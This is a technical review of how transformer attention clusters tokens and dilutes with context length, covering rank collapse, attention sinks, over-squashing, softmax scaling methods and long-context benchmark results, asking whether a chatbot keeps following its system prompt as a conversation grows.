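Dong and colleagues showed that a residual stream can prevent collapse. Dovonon and colleagues worked out when it does in a simplified model with the same attention weights and matrices at every layer. In the earlier example with two tokens, averaging leaves their mean unchanged and multiplies their difference by 0.4. If the value and output matrices together multiply each token's average by a number *h* before the layer adds it to the token's old vector, each layer multiplies the mean by 1 + *h* and the difference by 1 + 0.4*h*.

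If *h* is 0.5, the mean is multiplied by 1.5 and the difference between tokens by 1.2, so the difference shrinks relative to the mean. If *h* is −0.5, the factors are 0.5 and 0.8, so the difference grows by a factor of 1.6 relative to the mean. Without the residual stream, the factors are *h* and 0.4*h*, and the tokens become alike whatever the value of *h*.

In the general case, the eigenvalues of the combined value and output matrices replace *h*, and the fastest-growing combination eventually dominates. Even when the difference dominates, the tokens usually end up as different multiples of one vector, so the rank collapses although the tokens remain distinct.

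### Normalisation and masks

Dong and colleagues argued that normalisation doesn't help prevent collapse. Wu and colleagues disproved this with an example of two tokens under a causal mask, without a residual stream. The first token has settled at (0, 1) and the second is at (−0.5, −0.87). If the second token attends equally to both, averaging moves it to (−0.25, 0.07). The value matrix then adds twice the vector's first entry to its second, which gives (−0.25, −0.43). This is half the original vector, so normalisation returns the token to where it started. Without normalisation, the second token would stay at half length, so the value matrix would no longer cancel the first token's pull at the next layer, and the second token would end up aligned with the first.

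They also prove that, for suitable weights, tokens can settle into arrangements of any rank, and that a substantial set of inputs never collapses to rank one. This depends on the value matrices. If all of them are orthogonal, meaning that they only rotate or reflect vectors, tokens still collapse under broad conditions. In simulations, only small regions of starting points led to higher-rank arrangements.

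Masks can slow collapse but don't prevent it. For attention without normalisation or a residual stream, Wu and colleagues prove that tokens converge as long as one token can reach all the others, directly or through intermediate tokens. Let *r* be the number of steps that the farthest token needs, and let ε be a lower bound on every permitted attention weight. The differences after *t* layers are then at most a constant times

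$$(1-\varepsilon^r)^{t/r}$$

Under an ordinary causal mask, every token can attend to the first, so *r* is 1. If each token can attend only to itself and the token before it, *r* is 127 for a text of 128 tokens. With ε = 0.1, the bound shrinks by 10% per layer when *r* is 1, but by only about 0.03% when *r* is 3. Restricting attention to nearby tokens also lengthens the route from a system prompt to the latest token, so slower collapse doesn't necessarily mean better access to the prompt.

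In experiments with BERT's architecture and random weights, token representations collapsed under all four masks tested when the model used attention alone, though more slowly under the local masks. Adding only normalisation kept the differences between tokens well above zero. Adding only residual connections gave unstable results in the deeper layers, and adding normalisation as well stabilised them.

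### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention but adds little content. It is usually the first token, whose value vector tends to be short, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 80% of heads in Llama 3.1 405B form strong sinks, meaning that they give the first token an average attention weight of at least 0.3.

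Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks slow mixing. A head that has nothing useful to move can put its weight on the first token and leave the other vectors nearly unchanged. For instance, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the preceding token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker, whose value vector is the shortest in the example.

To test the argument, they changed a single word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much every token's vector changed at every layer of Gemma 7B. When they removed the start marker and repeated the measurement, changing the word affected the other tokens much more, and the attention weights in the heads they examined were spread more evenly. The experiment shows that this trained model relies on the start marker to limit mixing. But removing the marker also gives Gemma an unusual kind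 of input, so the result doesn't establish that a model trained without sinks would mix too much.

A different explanation is that attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, and the first token is always available. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) describes research along these lines, including designs that weaken sinks by adding gates to attention. The two accounts are compatible, since both treat the sink as a way for a head to do nothing. The over-mixing account also predicts that larger models and models trained on longer contexts need stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues found the first pattern in the Llama 3.1 family and the second in models they trained themselves.

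Attention sinks seem to start limiting mixing early in the network. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found widely spread attention in roughly the first fifth of the layers, and in some models only in the first layer. Mixing then dropped sharply as the first token's vector grew and the sinks formed. Removing this growth in Llama 3 8B also removed the sinks. If most heads mix very little information between tokens through the middle of the network, counting all 96 layers of a model like GPT-3 overstates how much its tokens are averaged.

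### Feed-forward layers and the late escape

Feed-forward layers can push apart tokens that attention has drawn together. *Training Communication-Efficient Mixture-of-Experts Language Models with Layer Re-Configuration* (2026) gives indirect evidence that they matter. It describes models of about 370 million parameters with seven attention layers in a row. At the higher of two learning rates, the token vectors in the early attention layers came close to rank one, and training later broke down. Models with Mamba-2 layers, which mix tokens differently, kept a much higher rank. But the experiment compares two kinds of mixing, so it can't show how much feed-forward layers between the attention layers would have helped.

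*Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi, 2026) studies what happens when training shapes the feed-forward layers. In the model, attention first pulls the tokens into a cluster, where they stay through most of the middle layers. Near the end of the network, the trained feed-forward layers can drive the tokens out of the cluster.

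The timing follows from the training objective, which combines the error of the final output with a penalty on large feed-forward weights. Only the final arrangement of the tokens affects the error. Counteracting attention at every layer would add a large penalty, so the objective is lower if the model lets the tokens cluster and pushes them apart just before the output. Isobe and colleagues prove that under the best possible weights, the tokens stay near the clustered state through the middle layers. They prove separately that tokens escape the cluster when they start in it and the feed-forward weights have had a single step of training.

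The model differs greatly from a chatbot. It has infinitely many tokens and no causal mask, random noise disturbs each token, and the attention matrices are fixed and symmetric. Training adjusts only the feed-forward layers, and the objective depends on the overall distribution of tokens, not on predicting the next word.

Measurements in trained language models don't clearly show a late escape. In the GPT-2 family, *transformers resist their own architecture* reports that effective rank rises slowly through the later layers, then drops abruptly at the end. *ShiftRAG* also found the greatest similarity in late layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw entropy fall in the middle layers and recover near the end, which looks like the predicted pattern, but they traced it to the length of the first token's vector.

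### When clustering is useful

A model that predicts the next token has to discard some differences between texts. "Tourists in London visit the" and "Visitors to London often see the" can both continue with "Tower", so their final vectors may well be similar. But if a system prompt requires French, the final vector must still differ from what it would be without that prompt. It therefore matters more which differences disappear than how many. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) likewise treats smoothing as a problem only when the model can no longer distinguish tokens it needs to tell apart.

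Some smoothing may even improve performance. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) reports that a modified attention head can help by collapsing token vectors into arrangements that suit the task. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that vectors from the compressed middle layers worked best for tasks in which a vector has to summarise a text, whereas generating text needed the full depth.

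### Does clustering grow with the length of the context?

No published study seems to have shown both that clustering increases with context length in a trained language model and that this increase harms task performance. Wu and colleagues used 128 tokens in their measurements, and the LessWrong study used at most about 512. Both studies tracked tokens through the layers rather than over a lengthening conversation.

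Sun and Hsieh come closer, with contexts of thousands of tokens. They kept the final tokens the same and shuffled the earlier text in ever larger blocks, which made it harder to compress. The vectors of the final tokens became more similar to one another in every model, including Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, though less so in the largest. But this experiment varied the regularity of the text, not its length. In a separate experiment, they measured accuracy on retrieval tasks, but they compared it with how strongly the final vectors depended on distant text, not with clustering.

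Other evidence comes from embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for search. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) cites findings that the vectors of longer texts lie closer together and are harder to tell apart, but disputes that this explains poorer performance. Three widely used models differed greatly in how tightly they clustered texts of the same length, yet performed about equally well in practice.

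In the French chatbot, the causal mask keeps the system prompt's vectors fixed, so only the vectors of later tokens could cluster more as the conversation grows. To test this, one would track those vectors at a single layer, subtract their mean, and check whether the chatbot stops replying in French when the vectors become more alike.

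## What does a longer context do to attention?

Because attention weights add up to 1, each new token takes some weight away from the others. Suppose one token is relevant, such as "French" in the system prompt, and its score exceeds the score of every other token by *D*. In a context of *n* tokens, its weight is

$$a = \frac{e^{D}}{e^{D} + n - 1}$$

If *D* is 8, the weight is about 0.75 at 1,000 tokens, 0.03 at 100,000 and 0.003 at one million. Dilution is this fall in a fixed text's share of attention as the context grows, and it happens within a single layer.

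To keep the weight at one half, $e^D$ must equal *n* − 1, so *D* must grow like the natural logarithm of *n*. It must be 6.9 at 1,000 tokens, 11.5 at 100,000 and 13.8 at one million. Each tenfold increase in length requires *D* to rise by only 2.3. An instruction of five equally relevant tokens has a small advantage, because together they get as much weight as one token with a score 1.6 higher.

The formula assumes that all the other tokens score equally low. If 20 later tokens match the query as well as "French" does, "French" gets at most 1/21 of the weight, however large *D* is. This could do harm if those tokens come from a pasted article about French grammar, but not if they come from earlier French replies and carry the same information.

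### Sharp heads and bounded scores

A head that matches sharply on content can avoid dilution at any length in current use. With *D* = 15, for example, the relevant token still gets 0.77 of the weight at one million tokens. But if a head's scores stay within a fixed range, dilution eventually sets in as the context grows. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, every weight lies between $e^{-\delta}/n$ and $e^{\delta}/n$.

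They also prove that such a range exists for every head that attends to the whole context, in a transformer with a finite vocabulary. The vectors that enter the first layer come from a finite table, so their size is limited. Attention only averages vectors, and a feed-forward network turns vectors of limited size into vectors of limited size. The queries and keys are therefore also limited in size, however long the input is. The theorem guarantees that every weight eventually becomes tiny, but the length at which this happens depends on δ.

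Veličković and colleagues measured δ by giving two Gemma models a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, δ averaged 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B, with maximums of 14.78 and 32.74. By the dilution formula, a head with δ = 5.69 can give half its weight to a single token only in contexts of up to about 300 tokens. The limit rises to about 2.6 million tokens for δ = 14.78 and over 100 trillion for δ = 32.74. Dilution should therefore affect the typical head even in short contexts, but hardly affect the sharpest heads. These figures come from a single file, and a longer input could contain more extreme scores.

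In a separate experiment, a small model with one attention head learned to find the largest item in a set of up to 16. It was right 98.6% of the time with 16 items, 53.8% with 1,024 and 12.4% with 16,384, as its attention spread out over the set. Sharpening the softmax whenever the weights were too spread out raised the last figure only to 14.0%. Sharpening has limits because the wrong item sometimes gets the highest score, and a sharper softmax can then give it even more weight. The largest test sets were about a thousand times the largest training size, a far more extreme jump than a long chat is for a model trained on long texts.

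Measurements in a language model suggest that dilution varies by layer. *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) tracked the entropy of the attention weights, which is highest when a head spreads its weight evenly. Entropy rose steadily with length only in the first two layers. Later layers seem to have kept their attention concentrated, but not necessarily on relevant content, because a head that puts most of its weight on an attention sink also has low entropy.

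### From dilution to clustering

Dilution can also make tokens alike. *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies a single attention layer whose query, key and value matrices are the identity. In the simplest case, every pair of tokens has the same cosine similarity ρ, between 0 and 1. A token's score is β for itself and βρ for every other token, so the difference is *D* = β(1 − ρ). The dilution formula then gives the weight each token puts on itself.

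If β stays fixed while the context grows, this weight shrinks towards zero and every token receives almost the same average. The table shows the result for ρ = 0.5 and β = 10 in a layer without a residual stream.

| Tokens in the context | Weight on itself | Cosine between tokens after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 100,000 | 0.0015 | Above 0.999 |

The cosine before the layer was 0.5 in every row. Depth is also the same in every row, so length alone produces the clustering.

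To counteract this, β can grow with length. Chen and colleagues set β = γ log *n*, where γ is a constant. They prove that as *n* goes to infinity, the cosine after one layer without a residual stream approaches

$$\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \gamma < \frac{1}{1-\rho} \\[4pt] \dfrac{4\rho}{1+3\rho} & \text{if } \gamma = \frac{1}{1-\rho} \\[4pt] \rho & \text{if } \gamma > \frac{1}{1-\rho} \end{cases}$$

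The boundary follows from the dilution formula. A token keeps half its weight on itself when *D* = log *n*, and since *D* is now γ(1 − ρ) log *n*, this happens when γ = 1/(1 − ρ). For ρ = 0.5, the boundary is at γ = 2, and the three limits are 1, 0.8 and 0.5. The residual stream weakens the clustering but doesn't move the boundary. If the layer adds its output to an old vector of length 1, the limits become 0.8, 0.64 and 0.5.

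Above the boundary, each token attends only to itself, so the tokens stay distinct but attention moves no information between them. The last token in a chat would then receive no information from the system prompt. A useful head has to operate near the boundary, where it can give substantial weight to a few other tokens.

This is the clearest formal link between clustering and length, since the theorems on collapse with depth keep the number of tokens fixed. But it relies on strong assumptions, including the identity matrices and the absence of feed-forward layers and a causal mask. A causal mask would weaken dilution for early tokens, such as those in the system prompt, because few tokens precede them.

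Chen and colleagues relax the assumption of equal cosines. If the cosines lie between two fixed values below 1, log *n* is still the right order, but the sharp boundary becomes a range of values of γ. Under a more detailed assumption about how the tokens are arranged, they find an intermediate regime in which each token attends to a small group of similar tokens. Their proof also holds when some tokens are exact copies, as long as the number of copies doesn't grow with the context. In their experiments, they pass random vectors through a single layer, which confirms the mathematics but doesn't test a trained model.

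*Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) proves a related result for an attention layer with random weights, as at the start of training. It assumes that the input tokens are at right angles to one another. Each token then has a different random set of attention weights, but over a long context the differences largely average out. The layer passes on the average of all the tokens at full strength and multiplies everything else by a factor proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens. The remaining differences are therefore ten times smaller with 10,000 tokens than with 100. Further layers shrink them again, so the effects of length and depth compound.

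They call this rank collapse in width, where width means the context length, *n*. It also appeared in untrained BERT-family models, and adding residual connections and normalisation to an attention layer didn't prevent it. Subtracting 1/*n* from every attention weight removed the shared average, and the tokens then stayed varied as the context grew.

This has limited implications for a chatbot, for two reasons. Training changes the weights, and the sharpest heads in Gemma are nothing like random ones. Tokens can also still differ in small but usable ways when the measured rank is near 1.

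### One vector for the whole conversation

The model predicts the next token from the last position's vector. This vector has a fixed size, so a longer conversation leaves less room in it for each piece of information. Over-squashing is the loss of information when signals from many tokens must pass into such a vector. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) measures it by how much the final vector changes when one input token changes slightly.

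They bound this sensitivity by summing the contributions of all paths from the input token to the last position. At each layer, a path either stays at the same position or moves to a later one, and its contribution is the product of the factors at each step. Each factor is the step's attention weight divided by a normalisation constant, plus 1 from the residual stream if the path stays in place.

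Early tokens have many more paths to the last position than later ones. With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 paths, the fourth has 3 and the fifth has 1. Most paths from the French instruction are relays, which pass through intermediate tokens. Every new message adds relays, but dilution can reduce the weight on each step, so the bound doesn't show whether the prompt gains or loses influence overall. The bound is also only an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as if they didn't depend on the input.

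Barbero and colleagues connect the bound to a copying test with Gemini 1.5. They gave the model a row of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last digit. From about 300 digits, the model began to answer "one". It did much better when the zero came first and they asked for the first digit, which is consistent with there being more paths from early tokens. But a hint that the answer was not necessarily a one also helped a lot. They suggest that the hint may have changed the attention weights. If so, the architecture hadn't made the zero impossible to find.

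They also prove a form of representational collapse, in which two different inputs produce almost the same final vector. This differs from clustering, which makes different tokens within one input alike. The theorem compares a sequence with a copy that has the last token repeated once. As the sequences grow, their final vectors become arbitrarily close if the effect of position fades with distance.

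When values get arbitrarily close, rounding makes them identical. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format called bf16, which between 0.5 and 1 can only represent multiples of 1/256. Suppose a head averages equally over a 0 followed by 1s. With 20 tokens the average is 0.950, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.952. bf16 rounds these to 0.949 and 0.953, so later layers still receive different values. With 50 tokens the average is 0.9800, and adding another 1 raises it to 0.9804, but both round to 0.9805. Later layers then can't use this average to distinguish 49 1s from 50.

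In Gemma 7B, the difference between the final vectors for such pairs approached the limit of numerical precision at about 50 repeated digits. The vectors converged later when the digits varied, and inserting a comma after every third digit kept them well apart in a copying task. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save time and memory, should make the vectors converge sooner.

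The theorem is about sequences that differ by a repeated last token, so it doesn't cover the French chatbot, where conversations with and without the instruction differ near the beginning. Ordinary conversation is also much more varied than a row of ones. But the rounding problem could still affect an instruction if every head spread its weight evenly. A single differing token among 600 would then change the average by 1/600, which bf16 can round away. A head that attends sharply to the instruction avoids this.

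### Raising the scores as the context grows

Since dilution depends on the logarithm of length, an obvious remedy is to multiply the scores by a factor that grows in the same way. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies each score by *s* log *n*, where each head learns its own *s*. The weight of the relevant token becomes

$$a = \frac{n^{sD}}{n^{sD} + n - 1}$$

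As *n* grows, this approaches 1 if *D* is greater than 1/*s* and 0 if *D* is smaller. With *s* = 0.168, the threshold is about 6. A token with *D* = 8 gets 0.92 of the weight at 1,000 tokens and 0.99 at one million, whereas ordinary softmax would give it 0.003 at one million. The weight of a token with *D* = 4 still falls from 0.09 to 0.01 over the same range. Scalable-Softmax therefore keeps attention on a token that clearly stands out but does little for a weak match.

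Nakanishi found the logarithm by training a 162-million-parameter model to learn a separate multiplier for each context length. The learned multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. In the main tests, models trained on 1,024 tokens had to find a seven-digit number hidden in a longer text. The ordinary model failed beyond short contexts, while the one with Scalable-Softmax usually succeeded up to about ten times the training length. At 8,000 tokens, the Scalable-Softmax model gave the number far more attention than the ordinary model, whose best head gave it almost none.

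Dilution may not explain the whole difference. Before testing, Nakanishi changed a setting of the rotary position embedding without retraining, which made the ordinary model worse even on short texts. Replacing softmax after training also helped much less than training with Scalable-Softmax from the start. *Bayesian Attention Mechanism* (2025) separately reports that Scalable-Softmax improved retrieval of a hidden passkey in long texts with almost all the position encodings it tested.

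*YaRN* (2023) extends the context of a trained model by slowing some of the rotations in the position embedding and multiplying both queries and keys by 0.1 ln(*r*) + 1, where *r* is the new context length divided by the old one. This multiplies every score by the square of that factor. When a model goes from 4,096 tokens to 65,536, *r* is 16 and the scores grow by a factor of 1.63. A token with *D* = 8 has a weight of 0.42 at the original length and would have 0.04 at the new one without this multiplier. YaRN raises the weight to 0.88. Scaling by log *n* alone would give 0.40, close to the original weight.

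The formula is a fit to the multiplier that gave LLaMA models the best text predictions. A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, extended from 4,096 tokens with YaRN, kept predicting text better as the context grew to 131,072 tokens. YaRN changes both the rotations and the attention scores, so this result doesn't show how much the scaling of the scores contributed. None of these tests measured whether a model follows its system prompt. Dilution is easier to link to retrieving a requested number than to obeying an instruction that no later message mentions.

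### No single rule for the scaling

YaRN's scores grow like the square of log *n*, which is faster than the critical order in Chen and colleagues' theorem. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, explain why different rules can suit different models. Let *N*(*t*) be the number of tokens whose score is within *t* of the highest, counting the top token itself. The critical multiplier is then of the order of

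$$\Lambda = \max_{t>0} \frac{\log N(t)}{t}$$

If the multiplier is much smaller than Λ, the head can't separate the top token from those that score closest to it, and if it is much larger, nearly all the weight goes to the top token. If 100,000 tokens all score 8 below the top, Λ is about 1.4. If 99 tokens score 0.5 below the top, Λ is 9.2. The head can therefore need a larger multiplier to pick out the top token from a hundred close matches than from a hundred thousand irrelevant tokens, so a conversation's content matters as well as its length.

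Hayase and Karakida tested scaling by powers of log *n*. Qwen-7B-Chat, trained on contexts of 8,192 tokens, predicted text two and four times that long best when the power was about 2 to 2.5. In a small GPT model trained from scratch on contexts of 1,024 tokens, the learned multipliers best fit a power of about 0.4 to 0.5. Estimates of the power from the attention scores alone were also well above 1 for Qwen and below 1 for the small model. The theory takes the scores as given, so it can't predict the right scaling until someone measures them.

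Several released models nevertheless use this kind of scaling. According to *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 used YaRN in two stages to extend its context from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, and Llama 4 Scout adjusts the sharpness of its softmax at run time to reach a reported 10 million. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes three models that combine YaRN with a softmax adjustment based on position and have contexts of up to 256,000 tokens.

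Scaling up the attention scores more doesn't always help. *Coarse Semantic Blocks for Efficient Training-Free Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 512,000-token prompts. Cancelling YaRN's extra scaling of the scores, while keeping its changes to the rotations, improved the results. Perhaps the heads' attention was already sharp enough at that length, and the extra scaling took weight from other tokens they needed.

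## How much do position and length still affect what models use?

Dilution and clustering matter to users only if they make a model's answers worse. To measure this, researchers place a fact or a question somewhere in a long input and count how often the model answers correctly. In 2023, moving a fact to the middle of 20 short documents could lower a leading model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. In large recent models, the drop is below three points in English. Inputs near a million tokens still lower accuracy on hard tasks, and some 2026 models still overlook a question placed among similar questions.

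### The 2023 experiment

In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. Each came with 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. The others were the passages without the answer that a search system ranked as most relevant. They moved the passage with the answer up and down the list and checked whether the model's output contained a correct answer.

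The table gives the accuracy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, in a version that accepts 16,000 tokens.

| Documents | Average tokens | Answer in first document | Answer in the middle | Answer in last document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,476 | 76.9% | 61.0% | 62.5% |
| 20 | 2,946 | 75.7% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| 30 | 4,419 | 73.4% | 50.9% | 63.7% |

The model answered 56.0% of the questions correctly with no documents, using what it had learned in training, and 88.6% with only the document that contained the answer. When the answer was in the middle of 20 or 30 documents, the model did worse than it did with none. Accuracy plotted against the answer's position forms a U, because the model does best when the answer is in the earliest documents (primacy) or the latest (recency). Tripling the number of documents lowered accuracy by ten points when the answer was in the middle, but by only 3.5 points when it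 was at the start and not at all when it was at the end.

Even in 2023 the curve varied between models. With 20 documents, Claude-1.3 differed by only about four points between its best and worst positions. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 showed recency but hardly any primacy, while the larger Llama 2 models showed the full U-shaped curve. Flan-UL2, which reads the documents without a causal mask, varied by 1.9 points on inputs no longer than those in its training, but dipped in the middle on longer ones.

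Liu and colleagues also replaced the search results with random Wikipedia passages. All the models became more accurate, but the dip remained. In another test, the models had to find the value for a given key among up to 300 pairs of random identifiers. Claude-1.3 was almost perfect, while GPT-3.5-Turbo fell to 45.6% at its worst position. Stating the key before the list as well as after it raised that score to 100%. Under a causal mask, the tokens in the list can attend to the key only if it comes first. But the same change hardly helped with the documents, so the difficulty there must have had another source.

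Adding documents lengthens the input, but it also adds passages that could mislead the model and can move the answer farther from the question. Harder reasoning may make any of these effects worse. Later experiments have tried to vary these factors separately.

### Position in recent models

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the 20-document test in four languages, with 500 questions in each. In English, the gap between the best and worst of five positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 21.6 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in the original test. The gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model. Most models still did slightly better when the document containing the answer was at the beginning or end, so the curve is still U-shaped, but shallow. It became flatter when DeepSeek's models reasoned at length before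 answering.

Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. The best of five positions will nearly always score higher than the worst, even if position makes no difference, and 2.1 points is only about ten questions out of 500.

The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the questions differ and Li and colleagues chose the irrelevant documents at random, which makes the right one easier to spot. But the 2023 models had a dip with random documents too, so easier distractors probably don't explain the whole improvement.

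Position can also matter in very short inputs. In a multiple-choice test in Chinese, GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by 20.8 points depending on whether the correct answer was option A, B, C or D. In English, it varied by 3.6 points. The options always appeared in alphabetical order, so the letter rather than the position may have caused the difference.

The shape of the curve also depends on the task. *MGAL* (2026), a multilingual long-context benchmark, reports the usual dip for tasks about words and paragraphs. But when models had to choose a missing sentence, most did best in the middle of the document, probably because they relied on surface cues such as shared words. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) reviews earlier work in which some models favoured the beginning and others the end.

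### Near the context limit

Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits*, argue that the curve depends on how much of the context window the input fills. They tested six open models with windows from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, placing a short passage at the beginning, middle or end of irrelevant text. In one passage, Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The retrieval question is whether Julie is younger than Julian, which is stated in the passage. The reasoning question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian, which the model has to infer.

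The dip in accuracy for passages in the middle was strongest when the input filled no more than half the window. In longer inputs, accuracy for passages at the beginning fell to the level of the middle or lower, while accuracy for those at the end held up. On reasoning questions with a full window, Llama 3 70B did best with passages at the end, then the middle, then the beginning.

Half the window is about 4,000 tokens for the smallest windows in the study and 64,000 for the largest. This could explain why researchers who used short inputs usually found a U-shaped curve, while some who used 100,000 tokens didn't. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, also reports that models often used the middle of long inputs better than the beginning.

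A system prompt sits at the beginning, so the loss of primacy matters more for it than the dip in the middle. If instructions behaved like these facts, "Always reply in French" would start in a good position and lose its advantage as the conversation filled the window. This is very uncertain, because each question in these tests points to the fact needed to answer it, and the models tested are now old.

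The share of the window is unlikely to be the direct cause, since a model doesn't compute with its maximum length. Veseli and colleagues suggest that the cause may be that models see more short texts than long ones in training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) supports a role for training. It follows Hunyuan-A13B as it trains on more and more long text. The model was at first poor at recalling facts placed 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, but further training removed much of this weakness.

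Position mostly affected whether the models found the passage. When Llama 3.1 70B answered the retrieval question correctly, it also got 76% of the matching reasoning questions right, compared with 42% when retrieval failed. After successful retrieval, reasoning accuracy depended far less on position, and for some models hardly at all. The questions had only two possible answers, so some of the successful retrievals must have been lucky guesses.

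### Length when the model can find everything

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put the facts for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with filler in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the facts and the question word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on the problems fell by 24.2%. Because the runs were separate, the model may still have failed to retrieve the facts while solving the problems.

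The filler in that test was essays, which might distract a model, so Du and colleagues replaced it with blank space and, in another test, masked it so that the model could attend only to the facts and the question. Accuracy still fell. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list dropped from 97% to 47%, and its accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped from 86.1% to 66.5%.

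The masked filler still changed the distance between the facts and the question, which affects the attention scores through the position embedding. The filler received no attention weight, so it can't have diluted attention or pulled the other tokens into a cluster. Du and colleagues link the loss to uneven coverage of positions in training.

When the blank space came before the facts, leaving them right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral 7B, so distance doesn't fully explain the drop either. The models could attend to the blank space in this test, so dilution may have contributed.

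Removing the filler restored much of the accuracy. With 26,250 tokens of essays in the input, Mistral solved 35.5% of the mathematics problems. When it first recited the facts and then solved each problem from the recitation alone, in a new short prompt, it solved 66.7%. Part of the gain may come from the recitation itself, which also raised accuracy from 70.6% to 76.2% without filler.

Larger models lost much less. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o fell by 7.0 points on the mathematics problems and 1.0 on the multiple-choice questions, and still added numbers perfectly. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points on the mathematics problems but lost 3.9 on the multiple-choice questions. Nobody checked whether these two models could recite the facts, so imperfect retrieval may account for some of their losses.

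### Distractors

The kind of text around a question can matter more than the amount. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of inputs of about 8,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. They filled the rest of the input with ordinary prose, other mathematics problems with solutions, or problems without solutions. The table shows how many points four 2026 models lost or gained when the problem moved from the end to the middle.

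| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unsolved problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | −4 | −32 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2 | −36 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +2 | −20 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | −32 | −56 |

All four models lost more in the shorter input, where the surrounding problems had no solutions. Greater length didn't always increase the loss. Among unsolved problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 32 points at 8,000 tokens and 18 at 64,000. Each figure comes from only 50 problems, so differences of this size could be noise.

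The effect of filler is clearest in the older MiMo-v2-Flash. At 64,000 tokens, with solved problems as filler, its accuracy fell from 96% when the problem it had to solve was at the end to 8% when it was in the middle. With ordinary prose as filler, the model did slightly better when the problem was in the middle. The five older models often answered the wrong problem. When the problem they had to solve was in the middle, 76% of their wrong answers matched the answer to one of the filler problems, compared with 22% when it was at the end.

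When Zhang and colleagues added a copy of the problem at the end of the 8,000-token input, all nine models came within four points of their normal accuracy, so the models could still solve it. But the copy also made it clearer which of many problems to answer, and the researchers accept that confusion between similar questions might explain the result just as well as position. They never put the problem at the beginning, so their experiment can't show whether the curve is U-shaped.

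In one way, this test resembles the French chatbot more than a search for facts does, because the model loses track of a request. The comparison is still loose, since special markers usually separate a system prompt from the rest of the conversation, while the problems in this test looked like the text around them.

### Up to a million tokens

The newest models can pick out one passage among near-copies in inputs far longer than most conversations. In a test called MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model must reproduce the reply to a particular one (*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) describes the set-up). The other replies serve as distractors. With eight identical requests, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 launch announcement for that model, reports these scores:

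| Model | 256,000–512,000 tokens | 512,000–1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

GPT-6 Astra scores perfectly on this task up to about half a million tokens, so its accuracy over that range is the same at every position, including the middle. The errors at greater lengths (3.7%) could be anywhere in the input, because the announcement doesn't break the scores down by position.

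Tasks that require more steps still show a clear loss. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between points in a network. In one version, the model must find the points that link directly to a given point. In another, it must explore outward from a starting point, step by step. Agentpedia, a website about AI models, quotes results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Scores run up to 100 and penalise both missing and wrong points. At a million tokens, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on direct links but 79.4 on exploration.

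The inputs belong to the same length class, so length alone can't explain that 18-point difference. On exploration, Mythos 5 fell about 12 points from 91.1 as the input grew from 256,000 tokens to a million. The older Claude Opus 4.8 fell about 18, from 85.9 to 68.1. But a longer list also contains more irrelevant links, so distractors, rather than length itself, may explain some of these losses.

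## Can the theory derive the lost-in-the-middle curve?

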